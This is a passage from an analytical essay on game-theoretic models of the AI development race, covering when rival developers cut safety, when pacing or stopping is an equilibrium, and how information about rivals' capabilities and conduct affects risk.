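For two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If μ = 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. In general, the risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is less than *en* − *e* + 1. If μ is larger than that, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ).

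### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the leader and the team in second place. Suppose that the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

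*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. The leader always wins, but the threat from the second team limits how careful it can be. Two extremely skilled teams will be just as reckless as two mediocre ones if the gap between them is the same.

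The average risk over all possible gaps is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is less than *e*. If μ is larger, the risk is higher than this by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ). The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams in two examples.

| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, μ = 2** | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| ***e* = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

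Ignorance is safest in both examples, and Armstrong and colleagues find that it is safest in general. Each increase in information makes the race more dangerous in the top row, but in the bottom row public information is safer than private information. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, which is impossible when the maximum is 1. If capabilities are public, a lead of 0.5 is enough, and the leader has at least that in a quarter of races. So even in this model, publicity does not always make a race worse. Hidden capabilities can also make pacing harder to sustain when rivals can respond to each other over time, as in a two-firm model cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

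As skill becomes more important, private information eventually becomes much safer than public information. For large μ, the risk is proportional to 1/μⁿ with private information and to 1/μ with public information. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if every team has low capability, whereas with public information the top two teams need only be close in capability.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the three risks in the top row rise to 60%, 66.7% and 67.2%. The private-information case is again an exception if μ is high, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

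### What happens when the leaders are level

If the top two teams are publicly known to be level, Δ is zero. The leader's safety is then zero too, and a disaster is certain.

Suppose that A and B are equally capable, both choose a safety level of 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth 0.4, so each expects 0.6. If A lowers its safety to 0.79, it wins for certain and expects 0.79. B can then win by choosing 0.78, and so on until both safety levels reach zero. Each team then expects a payoff of zero, but neither can gain by becoming more careful, because it would lose to a rival whose AI was certain to cause a disaster.

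Information matters most when the teams are equally capable. Suppose two teams each have a capability of 1, with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each knows that the other is equally capable, both choose a safety level of 0.

The average risk of 5/12 for public information is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if all developers lost their inability arguments at once, because it includes many races in which the leader is far ahead. If that loss revealed that the top two developers were only 0.1 apart in the model's terms, the risk at an enmity of 1 would be 90%.

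The model also suggests that a focal point would not be enough. Suppose two equally capable teams have an enmity of 0.5, and A is sure that B will choose complete safety. A expects 0.75 if it does the same, but almost 1 if it chooses just under complete safety, because it then wins for certain. So A gains by cheating when it is confident in B, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both teams would benefit from a binding agreement, since each expects 0.75 under mutual complete safety and nothing if they race. But they would need a way to enforce the agreement, which a public milestone does not provide.

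A worse disaster increases safety only if one team has a lead. In the earlier example, changing the value of a disaster from −10 to −50 reduced enmity from 0.3 to 0.1. A leader with a margin of 0.1 would respond by raising its safety from 1/3 to 1. If the margin is zero, safety remains at zero for any positive enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe that harms all players equally does not affect each player's decision about when to act, however large the catastrophe is.

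### How well the model fits AI developers

The model is based on reasoning about incentives, not on data about how developers behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) were cautious about it, writing that it would point to ways of making AI safer if its results held in more realistic models.

The prediction of zero safety depends on the higher score always winning. Between level teams, even a tiny cut in safety then turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. Real races involve luck. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by making a frontrunner's chance of winning rise gradually with its lead, Δ, according to the formula 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where a larger σ means more luck. Suppose Armstrong and colleagues' teams competed under that rule, with the difference in their scores as the lead. Two level teams with an enmity of 1 would each choose a safety level of 2σ, up to a maximum of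 1. If σ were 0.25, so that a lead of 0.25 gave a 73% chance of winning, they would choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 100%. Level rivals have a strong incentive to cut safety under either rule, but they cut it to zero only when the model leaves out luck.

The teams also choose only once, and none can respond to another's choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety a little as the others lower theirs. But teams that can respond in this way might also respond to restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can pause at any time. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard, meaning the rate at which a disaster may strike if it has not struck yet, is intermediate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an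 Idealised AI Race Experiment* likewise finds levels of risk at which always playing safe and always playing unsafe are both equilibria of its repeated game. In such cases the developers again have a coordination problem.

The case against stopping alone also changes if the other team can respond. Suppose A and B are level, enmity is 0.5, and A can withdraw publicly before B chooses its safety. If there are no other teams to beat, B then chooses complete safety. B gets 1, and A gets 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get from racing, which would end in certain disaster. Each team would still prefer the other to be the one that withdraws.

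This changes if a third team is close behind. If it is 0.1 less capable than B, B chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and A's payoff from withdrawing falls to 0.1. So it does not follow from the model that one developer's restraint achieves nothing. The effect of restraint depends on how far behind the next competitor is, and on whether the remaining leader uses its larger lead to improve safety.

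The model applies less to Greenblatt's argument, because it ends once a company has built powerful AI, and he expects a responsible company to do most of its good after that. It does suggest that, until then, a responsible company that is level with a less careful rival cannot be much more careful than that rival without falling behind. Greenblatt accepts this, and writes that responsible companies will have to act much like the others unless they have a huge lead.

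Another problem with applying the model is that it uses "capability" to mean a team's skill at building AI, while an inability argument is about what a finished AI system can do. Two developers might both lose the argument that their systems cannot help novices make biological weapons, even though one is well ahead in the race, with far more computing power and a much better system nearly ready.

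*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns, however, that the results of dangerous-capability tests often correlate with a model's overall capability. A developer might learn from a rival's results that it was falling behind, and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. To limit this danger, the paper suggests that developers could report only that a model has passed a high threshold. This would leave developers somewhere between private and public information, because they would know that a rival had reached the threshold but not how far beyond it the rival was.

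The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up one unit of its score. Developers that have lost their inability arguments and have no accepted safety argument to replace them do not have that option. If an AI is dangerous enough, the only completely safe choice may be not to build it. But the model is too bleak in assuming that teams take precautions only to avoid a disaster that ends the race. Real developers also have customers who want reliable products, and courts and regulators that can punish them for harm.

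### Changing the race

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging. Teams that coordinate in these ways might also agree to move away from the equilibrium when a race is particularly dangerous.

Some of Armstrong and colleagues' other advice could make such an agreement harder to reach. Based on their model, they favour keeping capabilities private when enmity is high or skill is the main factor, but they warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement requires. Developers that hid their progress might avoid learning that they were level, but would also find it harder to persuade one another that they had stopped.

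Bova and colleagues examine windfall clauses, contracts that reduce enmity by committing developers to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the leader can choose more safety. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner must donate half its windfall, and the developers regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a leader with a margin of 0.25 would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. They find that firms benefit most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause could take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that signing early would not put any firm at a disadvantage.

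If rivals are exactly level, however, donating half the windfall would leave safety at zero. Each team would still gain by taking fewer precautions than the other, as long as winning is worth even slightly more than losing. In the model, which leaves out luck, the clause would work for such rivals only if the winner gave away the whole windfall.

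## How large the danger must be before level rivals stop

In the one-shot model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, level rivals abandon all precautions however bad a disaster would be. Real developers choose repeatedly and can react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out how dangerous AI must be before two such firms would slow down purely to protect their own profits.

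### A race against safety

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees the other's choice at once. A firm's capability rises at its chosen speed and never falls. Safety, meaning the highest level of capability that existing safety methods can handle, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A racing firm's capability therefore grows faster than safety, and a firm that moves at speed *g* (pacing) matches the rate at which safety advances.

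There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the safety line. Once it is above the line, a disaster may happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far above the line that firm is. It continues during a pause, because the firms' existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm with capability *x*, whose rival has capability *y*, earns profits proportional to exp(α*x* − β*y*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*. They count a disaster only as the loss of those profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

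A synchronized loss is roughly a tie above the safety line, where two equally capable firms have models that existing methods can't make safe. The match is imperfect because a developer that "cannot rule out" a capability doesn't know which side of the line it is on. The disaster also has to be bad enough to put both firms out of business. If a novice made a weapon with one developer's model and governments punished only that developer, its rivals would have much less reason to slow down.

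### Three ranges of hazard

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the line, and two firms that start exactly on it. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and no disaster ever strikes. Per unit of current profit, each firm's future is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race forever, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Each firm's future is then worth

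1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Racing together is worth more than pacing together if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

Another, higher cutoff depends on how a firm would respond to a rival that always raced. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead. If it races instead of pacing, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α, since the rival advances at the same speed either way. But the leader alone determines the danger, so while the firm leads, it can avoid all risk by pacing. Racing is better only if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α.

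The main theorem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses these cutoffs to separate three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

In these equilibria, each firm's plan depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. Neither firm could gain by changing its plan from any position, whether level, ahead or behind. If the hazard rises with distance above the line, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the line the same value as the rising hazard does.

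Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table uses the profit formula to show what each combination of speeds is worth to one firm when the firms start level on the safety line and never change speed.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Firm races, rival paces | Firm paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
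| **0.9** | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| **1.2** | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so there is no coordination problem for a public milestone to solve, even if the public would much prefer them to stop. At hazards of 0.9 and 1.2, both firms would prefer mutual pacing.

The last column gives the pessimists' case against stopping alone. When two firms are level and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the hazard stays the same and the slower firm only loses profits. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a similar result from a model by Dziuda and colleagues, in which firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

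Universal racing nevertheless breaks down at a hazard of 1.2, because slowing down changes the rival's position. If A drops slightly behind, B becomes the leader and controls the danger. Racing is worth 0.313 to B per unit of profit, while pacing with a permanent lead would be worth 0.333. Even a short spell of pacing would give B part of that gain, and by protecting itself B would also protect A. A therefore has no reason to believe that B will race whatever happens.

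This contradicts *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which even a huge shared catastrophe does not slow the race. In that model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, no firm can win permanently. Firms earn profits continuously until a disaster strikes, and a leader can make one less likely by slowing down. The more strongly developers believe one of them is about to win permanently, the less the second model applies to them.

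### The middle range, where expectations decide

If the hazard were 0.9 and the firms had to commit to one speed forever, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A would do better by racing whether B paced (0.417 against 0.400) or raced (0.345 against 0.256). But the firms can change speed, so if A started to race, B would see this at once and race too, leaving A with 0.345. If A expects B to match its speed, it is therefore choosing between 0.400 for pacing and 0.345 for racing, and it prefers to pace.

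The ability to respond thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but it doesn't guarantee the better outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 units behind. The leader gains by pacing until the rival catches up only if the rival then paces too, which gives the leader a payoff of about 0.370, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival keeps racing after it draws level, the leader gets only 0.340.

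The loss of the inability arguments could serve as a focal point. If both developers expected pacing to begin then, each would have reason to pace, even without a treaty.

Level rivals might also need less confidence in each other than the earlier coordination table implied. In that table, a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back, because it got nothing if it held back alone. A firm that can see its rival's speed loses almost nothing by trying to pace, since it can go back to racing as soon as its rival does. This depends on seeing the rival's speed quickly and accurately, so pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model.

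If firms could not respond at all, they would still be in a stag hunt even at a hazard of 1.2. By the figures in the table, each firm would pace only if it were at least about 72% sure that the other would too.

### The cutoffs in yearly terms

The numbers in the example are illustrative, but the lower cutoff can be expressed as a yearly chance of disaster. Suppose that developers' profits double every year when they all race, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The lower cutoff is a hazard of about 0.35 a year, or a 29% chance of disaster each year. If β is half of α, as in the example, the upper cutoff is a 50% chance each year. If racing raised profits by only 10% a year, the cutoffs would be about 5% and 9%. The faster the business grows, the more dangerous AI must be before profit-seeking firms slow down.

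Few published estimates of the danger are this high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses 25% as its lower case. It also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Roussel and colleagues use 15%. These are total probabilities, so they have to be spread over some period before they can be compared with a yearly hazard. A 75% chance spread evenly over four years is 29% a year, right at the lower cutoff for firms with doubling profits. A 10% chance over the same period is less than 3% a year, far below that cutoff.

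This comparison is rough, since the real hazard would probably change as AI advanced. It also includes only profit, and an executive who doesn't want to die, or to kill anyone else, would stop at a lower level of danger. Still, if developers behaved as the model assumes, most of these estimates would be too low to stop fast-growing firms, even if every developer accepted them.

### Firms that stop too late

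The cutoffs apply to firms that start on the safety line. Two level firms that are already above it have a harder choice, because the danger continues while they wait. If they are a distance *D* above the line, safety needs *D*/*g* units of time to reach them. With a constant hazard, pausing until then and pacing afterwards is worth

(1 − *E*)/(*r* + λ) + *E*/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

where *E* = exp(−(*r* + λ)*D*/*g*). The first term is the value of profits during the wait. The second is the value of safe pacing afterwards, reduced because it comes later and because the firms may not survive to enjoy it.

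If the hazard is constant, racing has the same value at every point above the line. At a hazard of 0.9, that value is 0.345, which is also the value of pausing about 0.062 units above the line. Level firms closer to the line than this pause if they are following the pacing equilibrium. Level firms farther above the line race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started on it.

In the example, two firms that race from the safety line cover those 0.062 units in about 0.124 units of time. If a unit of time were a year, they would have about six and a half weeks to recognise that they had crossed the line and stop. Developers that spent several months arguing over whether a test result counted could miss the chance to stop.

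More danger gives the firms more time only up to a point. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit rises from 0.019 units at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.093 at 1.2, peaks at about 0.17 when the hazard is close to 5, and falls to 0.15 at 10. A greater hazard makes racing worse, but it also makes the firms less likely to survive the wait. Firms that believe they are unlikely to survive either way have less reason to give up higher profits in the meantime.

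The exact limit depends on how patient the firms are. A discount rate of 3 is very high if a unit of time is a year. The rate has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it makes firms unwilling to wait. If *r* were 1.1, the limit at a hazard of 0.9 would rise from 0.062 to 0.21 units, or from about six weeks of racing to five months.

A more important assumption is that firms cannot reduce the danger from models they have already built. A real developer can withdraw a model or restrict who uses it, which might move it back towards the safety line at once. It cannot do this once it has let the public download the model.

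*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that the hazard comes from developing AI and disappears once all firms have stopped for good. If the hazard is constant and higher than α, level firms that can see each other clearly will stop immediately, however far they have gone. A late stop therefore works much better when the danger comes from the next training run than when it comes from models already in use. Developers that have lost their inability arguments about biological weapons worry largely about models in use. *Racing to Ruin* is a closer fit if they fear losing control of an AI system while building it.

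### The threat of a renewed race

Firms can also keep pacing because each threatens to race if the other does. Under this strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until one races, and then both race forever.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that breaks away from pacing gives up a future worth 0.400 for one worth 0.345. The threat to race in response is credible because racing is the best response to a racing rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that permanent pacing from a tie on the safety line can be sustained exactly when, at the start and at every later point on the path, every firm would get at least as much from it as from mutual racing. The result holds even if firms have different profit functions, but it assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, so that racing remains a credible punishment.

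The condition must hold for each firm separately, so a large benefit to one developer cannot make up for a small loss to another unless the first can compensate the second. For example, a developer with a profitable business might be content to pace, while a newer company whose investors expect rapid growth would rather risk a race.

A grim trigger also ends cooperation permanently after a single breach. In the ordinary pacing equilibrium, by contrast, a firm that gets ahead can slow down while the other catches up, and then both resume pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety line will slow down only if its lead is at most about 0.29 units. With a larger lead, it prefers to race and keep its advantage. Near-equality therefore makes pacing easier here, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes the race as dangerous as possible.

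Cooperation between firms is not always safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that if *r* + λ is less than α, the firms can earn higher expected profits in the middle range than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one waiting while the other races. Each tolerates its rival's turn because it expects one of its own. But taking turns exposes everyone to a hazard that pacing would have avoided.

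### Slow safety work and additional rivals

The rate of safety progress, *g*, affects the result as much as the hazard does. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing firms would sacrifice little growth. If *g* fell to 0.1, the cutoffs would rise to 0.9 and 1.8. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing would then barely be an equilibrium, and only for firms exactly on the line, because firms even slightly above it would race.

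If developers lose their inability arguments before they have other safety arguments to replace them, that suggests their safety work has been slow, and the slower it is, the more a developer gives up by halting. Faster safety progress would help but might not be enough. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

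The model treats *g* as fixed, but developers can influence it. Safety research during a pause might raise *g* and let them resume sooner. Each developer would prefer the other to do this research, since both would benefit from it but the one doing it would fall behind commercially. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this slowdown an "alignment tax". If researchers need more capable models to make progress on safety, a pause could instead lower *g*, which would weaken the case for pacing. Greenblatt gives this as one reason for responsible companies to continue.

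Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result about stopping extends beyond two firms to any number that can see one another. The last firm still developing would prefer to stop, so the firm before it can stop without being left behind, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. With more firms, each must trust a longer chain of reasoning about the others, and the argument fails if even one does not.

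In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, which adds no danger as long as the leader has not gone above the safety line. Leaders could therefore begin pacing before developers that are well behind agree to do the same, but each of those developers would need to slow down when it reached the frontier.

### When developers disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard. Suppose instead that A puts it at 0.9 and B at 0.3. By B's estimate, mutual racing is worth 0.435 and mutual pacing 0.400, so A's threat to resume racing doesn't deter B, and B races. A then does better by racing too, because slowing down from a tie would lower its profits without reducing the danger. The same would be true if A put the hazard at 1.2. Among level rivals, the least worried developer therefore determines whether they all race. A public milestone has to convince that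 developer, and how worried the others are makes little difference.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as xAI's founder Elon Musk, publicly supported some kind of coordinated slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it. Zuckerberg argued that each company already had the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace, partly because it could face significant liability for harm. He may think the danger is as large as the others do, but his view of the incentives would have the same effect on an attempt to coordinate as a lower estimate of the danger. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities and the US president both dismissed the concerns behind the proposed slowdown as fearmongering.

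Firms that agree AI is dangerous could still end up racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. In the model, they may disagree about where the safety line is. If A believes both firms have reached the line and B believes they are still below it, B can keep racing while sincerely following the pacing plan, and A would see this as a breach. Under a grim trigger, this misunderstanding would start a permanent race between two firms that both wanted to pace.

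*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares a race with a common rule that binds every lab. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to 5.8%, and if racing carries a 25% chance, the rule reduces it to 3.8%. People who disagree about which estimate is right could therefore still agree that a common rule would make the world much safer. But in the 25% case, a racing lab acting alone accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by 1.7% a month, almost seven times what the common rule requires.

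The nearest formal treatment of a developer that flatly denies the danger is in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, and that its rival cannot tell in advance. In their numerical example, the hazard is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If firms take two units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the outcome depends on the probability that each assigns to the other being willing to stop:

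- Below about 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above about 17%, a firm can gain by stopping first, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

At a probability of 50%, the chance that two willing firms would never stop is at most 4.4%. These thresholds are low because the hazard is twice α and the firms are patient, so each stands to gain a lot if its rival turns out to be willing. But this trust helps only if the rival is in fact willing. A firm that never stops keeps advancing the frontier after the other has stopped, and with a constant hazard, disaster eventually becomes certain.

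## Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race safer

Developers willing to stop together may still race if they know too little about each other, but more knowledge does not always help. Its effect can depend on whether a developer learns about the capability of a rival's models or about the rival's conduct, meaning whether it is racing, pacing or has stopped. Learning that a rival's models are as capable as its own gives a developer a new reason to cut corners, but seeing a rival slow down gives it a reason to slow down too.

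When developers lose their inability arguments at the same time, they mostly learn where they stand relative to one another. Suppose developers A and B both announce in March that they cannot rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. Each learns roughly how far the other had got when it ran its tests, but not whether the other has since paused or begun training a stronger model.

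This distinction explains much of the disagreement between models about openness, since results about different kinds of information can both be right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other, so they can learn only where each team stands in the race, and that knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms continuously respond to each other's speed, so hiding it makes restraint harder.

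### Learning where a rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) drops this assumption for a race between two firms or states. A published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), applies the model to states.

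The researchers allow for luck with the same formula as Roussel and colleagues, but *m*, the decisiveness of the race, replaces 1/σ. A competitor that leads by Δ in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*Δ)). At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and in the limit of infinite *m* the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

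Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the three cases from 2013, in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). They find that knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on *m*. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

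Making capabilities public leads competitors to act more safely if it shows that they are far apart. The weaker one learns that it has little to gain from cutting safety, and the stronger one learns that it can be careful without much risk of losing. If capabilities are private, a weak competitor may cut safety in the hope that its rival is weak too. But competitors can also learn that they are close, and then a small cut in safety might decide the race. This danger shrinks quickly as *m* falls, because a small cut then improves the chance of winning only slightly.

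These comparisons average over every possible gap between the competitors, and a synchronized loss is more likely to reveal a small gap. Suppose two competitors know they are exactly level and both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and each extra victory is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity. The cost is ε/2, because its AI becomes more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway. Setting these equal gives

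*s* = 2/(*em*)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level competitors choose complete safety up to *m* = 2.2. They choose 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.22 at *m* = 10, so the risk of disaster is 63% and 78%. The averages conceal this. If the higher score always wins, the average risk in the main example is about 49% with either public or private information, but publicly level competitors face certain disaster.

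In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that even moderate uncertainty about technical progress makes competitors unwilling to race dangerously when they know they are close. By the formula above, at an enmity of 0.9, this is fully true only if a lead of 0.5 gives at most a 75% chance of winning. The researchers advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

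It is hard to measure how decisive a lead in the AI race would be. Emery and colleagues suggest that a lead would be more decisive if progress came from using more computing power with known methods than if it depended on discovering new algorithms. They expect luck to matter less as researchers learn what works. One of their examples is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to get one. If AI follows this pattern, publicizing who is ahead will become more dangerous as developers get closer to very powerful systems.

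Two Cold War examples show how the effect of knowing where rivals stand can depend on the gap between them. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, so accurate information about the gap might have prevented some of the build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower made the American satellite programme a higher priority, and it put its first satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and they show haste more clearly than reduced safety.

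The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. After a synchronized loss, several developers may have dangerous models, including developers that later lose the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises if the loser's precautions matter too, because each competitor then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. For evenly matched competitors with an enmity of 0.9 and *m* = 6, giving the loser's precautions equal weight lowers the safety level from 0.37 to 0.20.

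### Learning what a rival is doing

In the basic version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. An extension adds a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Before deployment, a model is invisible to the rival, earns no profits and creates no danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and A secretly starts to race. B notices only when A's faster progress becomes public, after a delay of *L*. By then A has a hidden lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress. B races in response but cannot catch up, because both firms have the same top speed.

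The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9. Until B's response reaches the market, A's profits grow at α − β*g* = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together reduce the value of future profits at a rate of 3.9, so their present value falls at 2.4. Once both firms are racing, A's profits grow at only α − β = 1, and their present value falls at 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

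(1 − exp(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9

per unit of A's profit at the start. With no lag this is 0.345, the value of mutual racing. With a very long lag it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that paces forever. Permanent pacing is worth 0.400, and cheating becomes more valuable than that once *L* exceeds about 0.61 units of time. At that point A's hidden lead is about 0.30 units of capability.

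The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| **0.75** | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| **1.0 or more** | Any | No limit |

If a unit of time were a year, firms facing a hazard of 0.6 would have to reveal their work within about a month, and firms facing 0.9 would have about seven months. The tolerable lag grows with the hazard because a firm that cheats also exposes itself to the danger. At 1.0 or above, cheating does not benefit a firm even if its rival never finds out. Below 0.5, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so visibility does not help. More patient firms can also tolerate a longer lag, because the reward for cheating comes early. At a hazard of 0.9, reducing the discount rate from 3 to 1.1 raises the longest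 tolerable lag from 0.61 to about 2.2 units.

Visibility makes pacing possible but does not by itself lead firms to pace. When two firms start level, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. (This result uses a less demanding test than the one behind the three ranges of hazard, since it does not check how the firms would behave if one fell behind.) At intermediate levels of danger, the firms therefore need a reason to expect pacing and a way to notice cheating in time. A public milestone might provide the first, but it does not provide the second. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator follow their research.

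### Detecting that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* examines how soon a firm must learn that its rival has stopped. In its model, stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Suppose the hazard rises as the technology advances, and firms have the same type of profits as in the previous example. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop when the hazard reaches α.

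Stopping first is riskier when the rival takes time to notice, because the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, which reduces the stopped firm's profits and prolongs the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this delay is random. In their earlier numerical example, with a constant hazard of 1, if each firm is certain that the other is willing to stop, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average delay is more than 15 units of time. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop. Each may still hold out for a while in the hope that the other stops first, but it gains less by doing so when detection is faster.

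Quick detection matters much more when firms have doubts about their rivals. If each firm suspects that the other may never stop, the outcome depends on which of the three zones of trust described earlier they are in. In one, firms always race. In another, they may either race or stop together. In the third, a firm can gain by stopping first.

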